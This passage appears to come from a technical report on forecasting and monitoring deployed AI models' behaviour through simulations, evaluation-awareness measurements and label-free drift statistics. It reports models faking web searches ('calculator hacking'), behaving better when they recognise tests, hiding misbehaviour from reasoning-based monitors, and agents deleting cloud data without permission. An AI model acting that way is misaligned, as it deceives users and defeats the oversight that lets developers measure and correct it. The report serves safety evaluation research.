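L = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)],

where a lower score is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). This score gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones, so a few of them largely decided the result. Leaving out the untrue facts would have put the simulation ahead on average, and leaving out lies about tools would have put it much further behind.

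The simulation scored better than Challenging Prompts on six of nine behaviours (p = 0.047). The researchers do not treat this as confirmation, because they corrected two data errors after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections weakened the simulation's result, which had originally been better on eight of the nine (p = 0.006).

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where rates changed most. Its forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.2's rate for eight of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. Developers most need to know about large changes, but they cannot know in advance which behaviours will change that much. Selecting behaviours that changed also guarantees a poor result for GPT-5.2's rate, because using it as a forecast assumes no change.

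The correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, measured on a logarithmic scale across 60 behaviour-release pairs, is less impressive than it looks because even a crude forecast will correlate well with the outcome when some behaviours are always a hundred times as common as others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviours, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates.

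According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company used its early forecasts mainly to check for large increases in misbehaviour. This use is sensible because the simulation correctly predicts the direction of large changes. The results do not support relying on it for exact rates or small differences.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses a browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. In a December 2025 post on production evaluations, OpenAI traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and reported that it made up most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour in production.

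Calculator hacking provides the best evidence that the audit for new faults can work. GPT-5 had not behaved this way, but the audit found the behaviour when the researchers later gave GPT-5.1 old conversations with GPT-5. OpenAI could therefore have discovered the problem before release. However, this is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the test.

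The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was also for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but in production it tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Where the errors came from

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after the release, giving GPT-5.4 conversations from its own deployment. The ratio of the forecast to the production rate then splits into two factors:

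r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

The factor r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4) shows the effect of using old conversations, since the model and the simulated environment stay the same. The factor r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4) shows the effect of simulating the environment, since the model and the source of the conversations stay the same. This is the one-at-a-time swap from the start of the report, with ratios instead of differences. Errors can cancel here too, so if old conversations double a rate and the simulated environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right by luck.

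For the largest errors, the environment mattered more than the age of the conversations. With a perfect copy of the production environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The calculator-hacking error was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that ran ChatGPT, and they have since fixed it. That would fit calculator hacking, which depends on how the model uses its browser tool.

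This is fairly good news for the method, because engineers can improve a simulated environment but cannot collect next month's conversations in advance. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, still described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. By July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a median environment error of 1.2 times for banned content and 1.5 times for misaligned behaviour. These figures come from simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, so they exclude any error from changes in what users ask.

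OpenAI's improvements changed the simulation so much that the company could no longer fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against production, an example of evaluation drift in a forecasting tool. By July 2026, GPT-5.4 was therefore the only ChatGPT release for which OpenAI had reported blind forecasts and then checked them.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, OpenAI compared two simulations instead of comparing a simulation with production. It ran both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on conversations from GPT-5.5. If the simulated environment halves both models' rates, their ratio is still correct. From this comparison, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in banned sexual content, from about 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall of roughly 40% in harmful replies about mental health. It found no calculator hacking, but this is less reassuring because the earlier simulation missed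 most of the calculator hacking in GPT-5.4.

Even a perfect simulation could mispredict production behaviour, because rates change while a model is deployed. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates and found that, for a typical behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next. For the behaviours that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of the variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

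### Tests that a model can recognise

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its current task is a test. It can make safety scores misleading because a model may behave better when it expects to be checked. In an invented example, a model never misbehaves on tasks it classifies as tests and misbehaves on 2% of other tasks. If it recognises 99% of test tasks, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.01 × 2% = 0.02%. If it misclassifies 5% of production conversations as tests, its production rate is 0.95 × 2% = 1.9%, or 95 times as high. Adding more test tasks of the same kind would make the measured rate more precise but would not close this gap.

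Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 by showing complete records to a fresh copy of the model and asking whether each came from production or a test. They also had separate copies search the written reasoning in the records for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about graders or oversight.

| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
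|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for deceptive scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

Across all ordinary tests, including mathematics problems and private coding tasks, the model identified 98.9% to 100% of records as tests. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on production records involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

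These detection rates show what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, but not how often it considers whether it is being tested while it works on a task, or whether doing so changes its behaviour. There is some evidence that it can: OpenAI writes that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results. The Longterm Wiki summarises an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal signals linked to recognising a test. The model then mentioned testing much less often, and its rate of misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. Suppressing these signals may have had other effects too, so reduced recognition may not explain the whole rise.

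A model's awareness of being tested can also increase during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, describes a training run in which it rose from 2% to 20.6%. Fewer mentions of being tested don't necessarily mean less awareness. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less than GPT-5.5 did, but it may have noticed just as often without writing it down.

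Deployment Simulation reduces this problem because its prompts come from real users. But an old conversation can still look artificial if the model's tools respond strangely. The risk is greater for agents, which may use tools hundreds of times in a single task.

### Simulated tools for agents

A coding agent reads files, runs commands and sends requests over a network, so its behaviour depends on those files and services as well as the conversation. By the time a developer replays the task, they have usually changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems would also risk the harm the developer wants to forecast, such as deleted data or a leaked password.

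OpenAI's answer is tool simulation, in which another language model writes the response that each tool would probably have given. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex. The simulating model had several aids:

- The record of the original task, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary fault.
- A copy of the code as it was at the time, in which the simulator could run commands that needed no outside access.
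- A database of real tool calls and responses from other tasks.
- Read-only access to network services.

In a test of realism, a judge model saw one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and had to pick the real one. If it could not tell them apart, it would pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them.

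Later results were slightly worse. The simulated version won 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Both tests used a newer judge, which may have been better at spotting imitations. Another possible reason is that the original record helps less when the new model approaches a task differently. The simulation is therefore probably least realistic where the new model's behaviour has changed most.

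There has been one encouraging check of the forecasts for agents. Simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. When OpenAI monitored its staff's use of the model, it found an increase of similar size.

OpenAI ran both its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 Codex tasks. The monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 tasks for Sol and 34 for Astra, a fall of 53%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison has two other weaknesses.

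One is evaluation awareness. Astra's reasoning showed signs of it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so the simulation may not explain the whole difference. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, but does not rule out awareness that the model did not state.

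The monitor is the other weakness, because it relies partly on the model's written reasoning. The same system card reports that Astra's reasoning contains less evidence of its misbehaviour than Sol's. Some of the fall in flags may therefore be due to the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour, even though OpenAI used the same monitor for both models.

### Public conversations as a substitute

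Outside researchers cannot see ChatGPT's recent traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its creators collected them by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether conversations two to three years old could still predict how new models behave. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply for each of about 100,000 of these conversations.

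Old conversations from WildChat predicted production behaviour less accurately than recent traffic, but better than one might expect. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent production data. Forecasts from WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Testing with WildChat conversations also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, at a rate similar to the rate in production. This suggests that some faults depend more on the model than on the details of what people ask.

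Recent traffic was a much weaker guide to behaviour that involves tools or long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors were about 37 times as large for the six behaviours most relevant to agents. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for misaligned behaviour as a whole, so a few extreme misses may have inflated it.

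Outsiders also usually cannot read a model's full reasoning, and that reasoning helps a grader tell a lie from a mistake. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for replies that conceal uncertainty.

Public data also allows comparisons between companies, which do not share their private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. WildChat contains mostly everyday requests, so it would be surprising if it measured high-stakes behaviour this well. Both methods may instead be measuring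 general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models, although replacing it with another OpenAI model, o3, hardly changed the order.

### What the simulation cannot see

A simulation can reveal a fault only if one of the sampled conversations triggers it. If a fault occurs at rate r, the chance of seeing it at least once in N conversations is

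1 − (1 − r)^N.

A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations. OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Severe harm that rare could still occur many times in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so developers also need tests that deliberately try to provoke it.

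Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards. If a company samples them at 100 times their natural rate, it counts each fault in them as one-hundredth of a fault. This would make estimates for known risks more precise, but the company would have to know which conversations are risky.

The audit must also be able to detect new faults. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers audited about 700,000 production conversations, found no new kind of misbehaviour, and concluded that none occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. A fault at that rate would appear about 20 times in the sample, and the conclusion rests on the assumption that the audit never misses a fault that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is the only real case that supports this assumption. An audit designed to find deception may also miss other faults,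 such as the flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update.

Recent traffic comes from people using the old model, so it lacks new kinds of use. If the new model is the first that can control a web browser, for example, past traffic contains no requests to do so. New products, changes to privacy settings and events in the news can also change what people ask. The results for the GPT-5 series show that forecasts can remain valid despite changes between similar models, but they are weak evidence about how forecasts perform after a large jump in ability.

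Users also adapt to a model, but the simulation ends before they can. It takes a conversation users had with the old model and has the new model write one reply, which no user reads. If the new model is more agreeable, people might confide in it more or stop checking its answers, and neither change would appear in the simulation. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but simulated users may not adapt as real ones do.

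This also limits which measures a company can forecast. The customer-support company in the earlier example counts a case as solved only if the customer does not write again within a week. It could replay old messages to a new model and grade the replies for accuracy or tone, but it could not find out whether those customers would have written again. To measure that, it would have to show the new model's replies to some real customers. After a full release, the company could use label-free detectors to notice when its customers' messages no longer resemble the ones it replayed.

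## Statistical monitoring with few or no labels

A company often learns whether a prediction was right only weeks later, or never. In the meantime it can watch the model's inputs and outputs, which it already has. They can reveal some drops in accuracy but not all of them. Suppose that a bank's fraud model flags every small purchase made at midnight (the figures are invented):

- In January, 10% of purchases are small ones at midnight, and 80% of those are fraudulent.
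- In June, 10% of purchases are small ones at midnight, and 5% of those are fraudulent.

The inputs have the same distribution in January and June, and the model flags 10% of purchases in both months, but the share of correct flags falls from 80% to 5%. Any statistic that the bank computes from inputs and outputs alone also has the same distribution in both months, so an alarm based on it goes off as often in January, when nothing is wrong, as in June. Collecting more purchases doesn't help. A canary test, which repeats a small fixed set of tasks, wouldn't help either, because the system itself has not changed.

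To detect this concept shift, the bank needs either correct labels for some recent purchases or a further assumption about what can change. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) similarly say that correcting a model from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the shift.

### Comparing old and new inputs

The population stability index (PSI) sorts cases into bins, such as ranges of customers' ages, and compares the share in each bin at two times. If bin i held a share p_i of the old data and holds a share q_i of the new data, then

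PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i).

The difference and the logarithm always have the same sign, so no term is negative and changes in different bins cannot cancel out. Suppose that three bins held 50%, 30% and 20% of cases and now hold 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

PSI = (−0.10) ln(0.8) + 0 + (0.10) ln(1.5) ≈ 0.022 + 0 + 0.041 = 0.063.

The number of cases determines whether a PSI of 0.063 is large. Even when nothing has changed, the PSI between two samples of n cases each averages about 2(B − 1)/n, where B is the number of bins. With three bins and 100 cases per sample, this average is 0.04, so 0.063 could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 cases per sample, the average is 0.0004, and 0.063 would be a clear sign of change. A fixed alarm threshold will therefore produce more false alarms for a product with little traffic.

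Two-sample tests, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test described earlier, take the number of cases into account. In the example, the cumulative shares fall from 50% and 80% to 40% and 70%, so the largest gap is 0.10. For a continuous quantity and two large samples of n cases each, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36√(2/n). A gap of 0.10 is therefore significant once each sample has about 370 cases.

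Both methods work better on a single number than on a photograph or a page of text. Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the model's outputs instead of its inputs. In their example, a hospital trains a pneumonia model in August. For several months it marks about 0.1% of X-rays as positive, but in January it marks 5%. Since the model is the same, the X-rays must have changed. In an experiment with handwritten digits, the researchers removed half the examples of one digit from one sample. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the classifier's outputs detected the change more often than a leading test on the images.

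### Why an input alarm need not mean harm

If the model's error rate e_i in each bin i stays the same, moving cases between bins changes the overall error rate by Σ (q_i − p_i)e_i. The table shows the effect of the same shift, which has a PSI of 0.063, on three invented models.

| Error rates in the three bins | Old error rate | New error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6%, 6%, 6% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 2%, 5%, 20% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
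| 20%, 5%, 2% | 11.9% | 10.1% |

The shift leaves one model's error rate unchanged, raises another's and lowers the third's. The PSI cannot distinguish these cases because it does not use the error rates.

Label shift can also be harmless. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) gives an example with two easily separated classes. One class falls from 70% of cases to 30%, but a model that separated the classes well before still does so afterwards. Podkopaev and Ramdas also fed altered images of handwritten digits to a network trained on clean ones. Moving the digits sideways or up and down looks like the least harmful change to a person, but it harmed the network the most.

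Engineers use changes in inputs as a substitute for measuring performance. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found only a weak correlation between measured input changes and actual losses in performance.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, simulated the monitoring of two commercial chest X-ray systems at two NHS trusts in Britain. At one trust, they looked for unusual scans without using labels, by converting each X-ray into a list of numbers with an image model. Most of the outliers had image-quality problems that staff could fix. Finding these problems is useful, but it doesn't show that the systems misread those scans.

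The researchers also monitored the systems' outputs with cumulative sum charts, which add up small pieces of evidence as cases arrive. If a system normally reports a finding in a fraction p of similar patients, the evidence that the odds of reporting it have doubled changes by

ln(2 / (1 + p)) after a positive output, and ln(1 / (1 + p)) after a negative one.

With p = 0.10, a positive output adds 0.60 and a negative one subtracts 0.10. The total therefore tends to rise only if positives become more common than expected. The researchers adjusted p for each patient's age and sex and used simulation to set an alarm level with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. They found few changes in the outputs. But accuracy can fall while the rate of positive findings stays stable, as in the bank example.

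A company with few labels can ask users whether they agree with a model, but agreement may rise without any improvement in accuracy. Four readers at each of two trusts reviewed the systems' X-ray findings in ten sessions over three months. Agreement stayed stable at one trust and rose at the other. Neither vendor updated its system, and the X-rays came from a fixed random sample, so improved accuracy is unlikely to explain the rise. Luis and colleagues suggest that the readers were becoming more inclined to trust the systems.

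### Estimating performance under label shift

Some strong assumptions make it possible to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One is label shift, where the mix of classes changes but the distribution of inputs within each class does not. A fixed model's old confusion matrix (how often it gives each answer for each true class) therefore still applies.

For a model that flags cases, let s be its sensitivity, c its specificity and π the current rate of the condition. The share of cases it flags is

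a = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π).

The team can observe a directly, and it knows s and c from the old labelled data. Solving for π gives

π = (a − (1 − c)) / (s + c − 1).

The sepsis model in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.96. If the share of flagged patients rises from 5.0% to 7.6%, the estimated sepsis rate rises from (0.050 − 0.04)/0.56 ≈ 1.8% to (0.076 − 0.04)/0.56 ≈ 6.4%. The hospital can then calculate, without waiting for new diagnoses, that the share of correct alerts has risen from about 22% to about 51%.

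With more than two classes, the same argument gives a system of linear equations. Let C be the matrix whose entry C_ij is the probability of answer i when the true class is j, a the vector of current answer rates and π the vector of current class rates. Then

a = Cπ, so π = C⁻¹a.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this estimate approaches the true rates as the samples grow, given three assumptions:

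- The distribution of inputs within each class has not changed.
- Every class in the new data also occurred in the old data.
- The matrix C has an inverse, so the model's answers differ enough between classes.

The model doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated, but a weak model makes the estimate imprecise. For the sepsis model, a one-point error in the share of flagged patients causes an error of 1/0.56 ≈ 1.8 points in the estimated sepsis rate. If sensitivity and specificity were both 0.55, the resulting error would be 10 points.

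Once the team has the new rates, it can retrain the model, weighting each old example by how much more common its class has become. In experiments with handwritten digits and small photographs, this improved accuracy under simulated label shift. Lipton and colleagues warn that correcting for a shift that has not happened can damage a model, because the estimated weights contain noise. They suggest testing for a shift before correcting for it.

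A more serious problem arises when the inputs within each class have also changed. In tests of version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model, specificity at 60% sensitivity was 0.96 at MetroHealth but 0.88 in Oregon. With Oregon's sepsis rate of 6.4%, this implies that the model flagged about 15% of patients there. An analyst who applied MetroHealth's figures to those alerts would estimate a sepsis rate of (0.151 − 0.04)/0.56 ≈ 20%, about three times the true rate, because the formula counts all the extra alerts as evidence of more sepsis when many were false alarms.

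The analyst could catch some of these errors without labels. If only the class rates have changed, reweighting the old cases to the estimated new rates should make their inputs look like those of the new cases. If a large difference remains, the assumption is wrong. A close match doesn't prove it right, because concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged.

### Measuring disagreement between models

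Another approach uses underspecification by tracking disagreement between models that fit the training data equally well. If two such models give different answers to a new input, at least one is wrong. Growing disagreement therefore suggests that the training data do not determine the right answers for the new inputs.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, built a monitor called D3M on this idea. It works in three steps:

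1. Train a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores instead of one fixed set of scores. Drawing from this distribution gives many alternative sets of answers, while the average serves as the deployed model.
2. Take many random batches of m held-out inputs. For each batch, draw K alternative sets of answers and record the highest rate at which any of them disagrees with the deployed model.
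3. Do the same with a batch of m production inputs, and raise an alarm if the result is at or above the 1 − α quantile of the held-out results.

If ŷ_i(k) is the answer to input i in alternative k and ȳ_i is the deployed model's answer, the recorded value is

φ = max over k of (1/m) Σ 1{ŷ_i(k) ≠ ȳ_i},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 95% of held-out batches of 50 inputs have a φ below 14%. If some alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 12 of 50 production inputs, φ is at least 24%, and a monitor with α = 0.05 raises an alarm. It needs no labels at this stage and no access to the training data, which helps hospitals that cannot keep patient records on every machine.

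The formal guarantee applies to an idealised two-class version of D3M, which searches through every model of a given type that does well on the old data. If the highest rate at which any of these models disagrees with the deployed one is greater on new inputs than on old ones, the idealised monitor will detect the shift with high probability, given enough inputs. If none of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on new inputs than on old ones, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the training set grows. D3M itself samples alternative models instead of searching through all of them, so the guarantee does not apply to it exactly.

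The idealised monitor can miss a harmful shift. If alternative models already disagree strongly with the deployed model on old inputs, d₀ may be at least as large as d₁. In that case, more production data will not make detection likely. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a better deployed model reduces this risk, because accurate models can disagree on fewer of the old inputs.

Assuming that the rule connecting inputs to right answers has not changed, the researchers prove that any rise in the deployed model's error implies that some equally good model disagrees with it more than before. They try to prove the converse for cases where disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper limit on how much the probability of any event can change between the old and new inputs, and ε is an upper limit on the alternative model's error on old data. But disagreement between two models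 is such an event, so its probability cannot rise by more than κ, and no real shift can satisfy the condition. An alarm from D3M is therefore a good reason to collect labels but not proof that accuracy has fallen.

The table shows how often three methods detected shifts known to reduce accuracy. Each check used 50 unlabelled inputs, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%. Detectron, an earlier disagreement method, needs the training data and retrains models at every check. The output test is the one Lipton and colleagues proposed for label shift.

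| New data | D3M | Detectron | Output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 46% |
| A rebuilt test set of small photographs | 74% | 83% | 12% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 99% | 96% | 87% |

D3M performed nearly as well as Detectron with much less computation per check, but its results varied a lot. On the heart-disease records, its detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs with different random seeds. With ten inputs per check, it detected the shift in those records 38% of the time. D3M also has a temperature setting that controls how random the alternative answers are. Setting the temperature too high can make D3M raise alarms constantly, so a team has to tune it on held-out data.

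Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on records from before 2018. Its performance hardly fell in the half-years that followed, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then gave it a growing share of patients from other age groups. Its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the change about as well as the best alternatives.

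### Checking labelled cases again and again

A team that can label some recent cases can measure errors directly, including errors from concept shift. It must then decide whether a rise in errors is more than chance. An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm when used once. If the team tests a fresh batch every week for a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%.

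Testing all the data collected so far, instead of a fresh batch each time, slows the build-up of false alarms but does not stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated sequences of up to 1,000 yes-or-no outcomes and repeatedly calculated an ordinary lower bound on the average as each sequence grew, with a nominal error rate of 10%. At any one sample size, the bound was wrong at about the nominal rate, but the share of sequences in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

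One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate δ among all the tests, for example by giving test number i a share of 6δ/(π²i²). These shares never total more than δ, however long the testing continues. With δ = 0.10, however, the hundredth test would need a significance level of about 0.000006. This correction is too strict because it doesn't account for successive tests sharing most of their data.

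Podkopaev and Ramdas use a confidence sequence instead. This is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a chosen probability, so a team can check them after every new label. Let R₀ be the model's true error rate under test conditions and R_t its average error rate over the first t labelled production cases. The monitor calculates an upper bound U on R₀ and a lower bound L_t on R_t such that

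P(R₀ > U) ≤ δ₀ and P(L_t > R_t for any t) ≤ δ₁.

The monitor raises an alarm when L_t > U + ε, where ε is the rise in error rate the team will tolerate. Suppose the error rate has never risen by more than ε, so R_t ≤ R₀ + ε throughout. If both bounds hold, then L_t ≤ R_t ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε, and no alarm can occur. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to fail, which has a probability of at most δ₀ + δ₁ over the whole life of the monitor.

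The guarantee holds for any kind of shift, even if production conditions keep changing while the monitor runs. It requires independent cases and a measure of error with a known maximum, such as 1 for a wrong answer. The labelled cases must also represent production. A bank that labels only the purchases its staff investigate will learn the error rate for those purchases, not for all purchases. Late labels delay the alarm but don't invalidate the guarantee.

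This protection against false alarms makes the monitor slow to detect small rises in the error rate. In one of the simulations, 1,000 test cases gave an upper bound about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. With a measured rate of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only if the lower bound exceeded 17.5%. It would probably never raise one for a steady error rate of 16%, although that 6-point rise exceeds the tolerance.

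The running average can also hide a recent change. If a model makes 10% errors on its first 10,000 labelled cases and 20% after that, the average reaches 15% only after another 10,000 cases. A team can avoid this by starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This weakens the guarantee, which no longer limits the chance of ever having a false alarm, only how often false alarms occur. The average wait before the first one is at least 1/δ steps. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) applies a related method to harmful shifts and shows that the expected delay is shorter when the rise in loss is larger.

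### Combining a few labels with a model's judgement

A company can often have a language model judge thousands of outputs for less than it costs to have people check a few hundred. The judge's error count may be biased, but a small labelled sample can measure the bias. Let ℓ be 1 if an output is really wrong and 0 otherwise, and let j be 1 if the judge marks it wrong and 0 otherwise. The true error rate is

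E[ℓ] = E[j] + E[ℓ − j].

The company can estimate E[j] from a large unlabelled sample of N outputs and the judge's bias, E[ℓ − j], from a labelled sample of n:

estimate = (1/N) Σ j (unlabelled) + (1/n) Σ (ℓ − j) (labelled).

Suppose the judge flags errors in 8% of 10,000 replies from a customer-support assistant. On 200 other replies, the judge flags errors in 9%, while human reviewers find them in 13%. The judge therefore understates the error rate by 4 percentage points on those 200 replies, and the corrected estimate for the 10,000 is 8% + (13% − 9%) = 12%.

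This estimate is more precise than the 13% from human labels alone if the judge and the reviewers usually agree on individual replies. If the judge catches 17 of the 26 real errors in the labelled sample and wrongly marks one good reply, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, compared with 2.4 points for the 200 labels alone. Matching that precision with human labels alone would take about 450 labels. But if all 18 replies the judge marked were good, the standard error would be about 3.3 points, and the company would do better to ignore the judge.

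A weight η on both of the judge's terms lets the company rely on the judge more or less:

estimate = η · (1/N) Σ j (unlabelled) + (1/n) Σ (ℓ − ηj) (labelled).

With η = 1 the estimate is 12%, and with η = 0 it is 13%, the estimate from the labels alone. The judge's two terms cancel on average for any η, so the estimate is unbiased as long as the company chooses η before seeing the data. The best η is larger when the judge's marks correlate more strongly with real errors.

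*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines this estimate with a confidence sequence. Its method, PPRM, calculates a corrected estimate at each step, sets η from earlier steps, and raises an alarm under the same rule as before. It has the same kind of limit on false alarms, even if the judge is poor. But it needs some true labels at every step, and the labelled and unlabelled outputs must come from the same distribution. If a provider replaces the judge with a new version between steps, the estimate stays unbiased because PPRM uses the new version's marks on labelled outputs to correct for its bias.

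The experiments used one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to images, and the classifier's average error passed the permitted limit at step 600. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 760, and the method of Podkopaev and Ramdas, using only the labels, did so at about step 800. A method with no production labels raised no alarm during the experiment. PPRM also helped when the classifier's own confidence replaced a separate judge, raising an alarm at about step 760 instead of 790.

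The language-model experiment monitored Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, as it answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200, the questions included harder ones that a larger Qwen model had answered incorrectly. The average error passed the limit at step 280. PPRM raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 using labels alone, which cut the delay by 12%, from about 250 steps to 220.

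The alarm came earlier with a better judge. On average, it came at step 509 with a three-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge and at step 450, about 170 steps after the limit, with GPT-4.1. Both results used an adaptive weight η. Fixing η at 1 delayed the alarms to steps 528 and 461, so adapting it helped the weaker judge more.

The savings are modest, and the delay was long even with the best judge. The experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a team wanting a stricter limit would have to wait longer. The shifts were also artificial, although the researchers found similar benefits in a simulated radio link, where the receiver already knows some of the transmitted symbols and can use them as labels.

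PPRM can be slower than using labels alone. A single error measurement lies between 0 and 1, but the corrected one can lie anywhere between −η and 1 + η. With η = 1, this range is three times as wide, and the confidence sequence has to account for it. Zhang and colleagues show that PPRM is faster only if the judge reduces the variance enough to outweigh the effect of the wider range.

### Separating a changed population from a broken pipeline

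An alarm does not show whether to retrain the model or repair the software that prepares its inputs. Leest and colleagues illustrate this with a music-streaming service that predicts which customers will cancel. The model's inputs suddenly show less listening. If customers are really listening less, more of them will probably cancel. But the software may instead have failed to match some customers with their listening records and filled in zeros, and those customers are no more likely to cancel than before.

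Existing methods for estimating accuracy without new labels usually assume either that the population has changed or that the software now records the same people differently. Importance weighting suits the first change and gives more weight to old labelled records that resemble the new inputs. Optimal transport suits the second and pairs old records with new ones, carrying over the old labels. The researchers simulated both kinds of change and measured each method's error in estimating the model's F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are right with the share of cases found.

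| What changed | Assume no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Listening records failed to match | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well when its assumption was right, but did worse than assuming no change when its assumption was wrong. When both changes happened at once, neither method helped.

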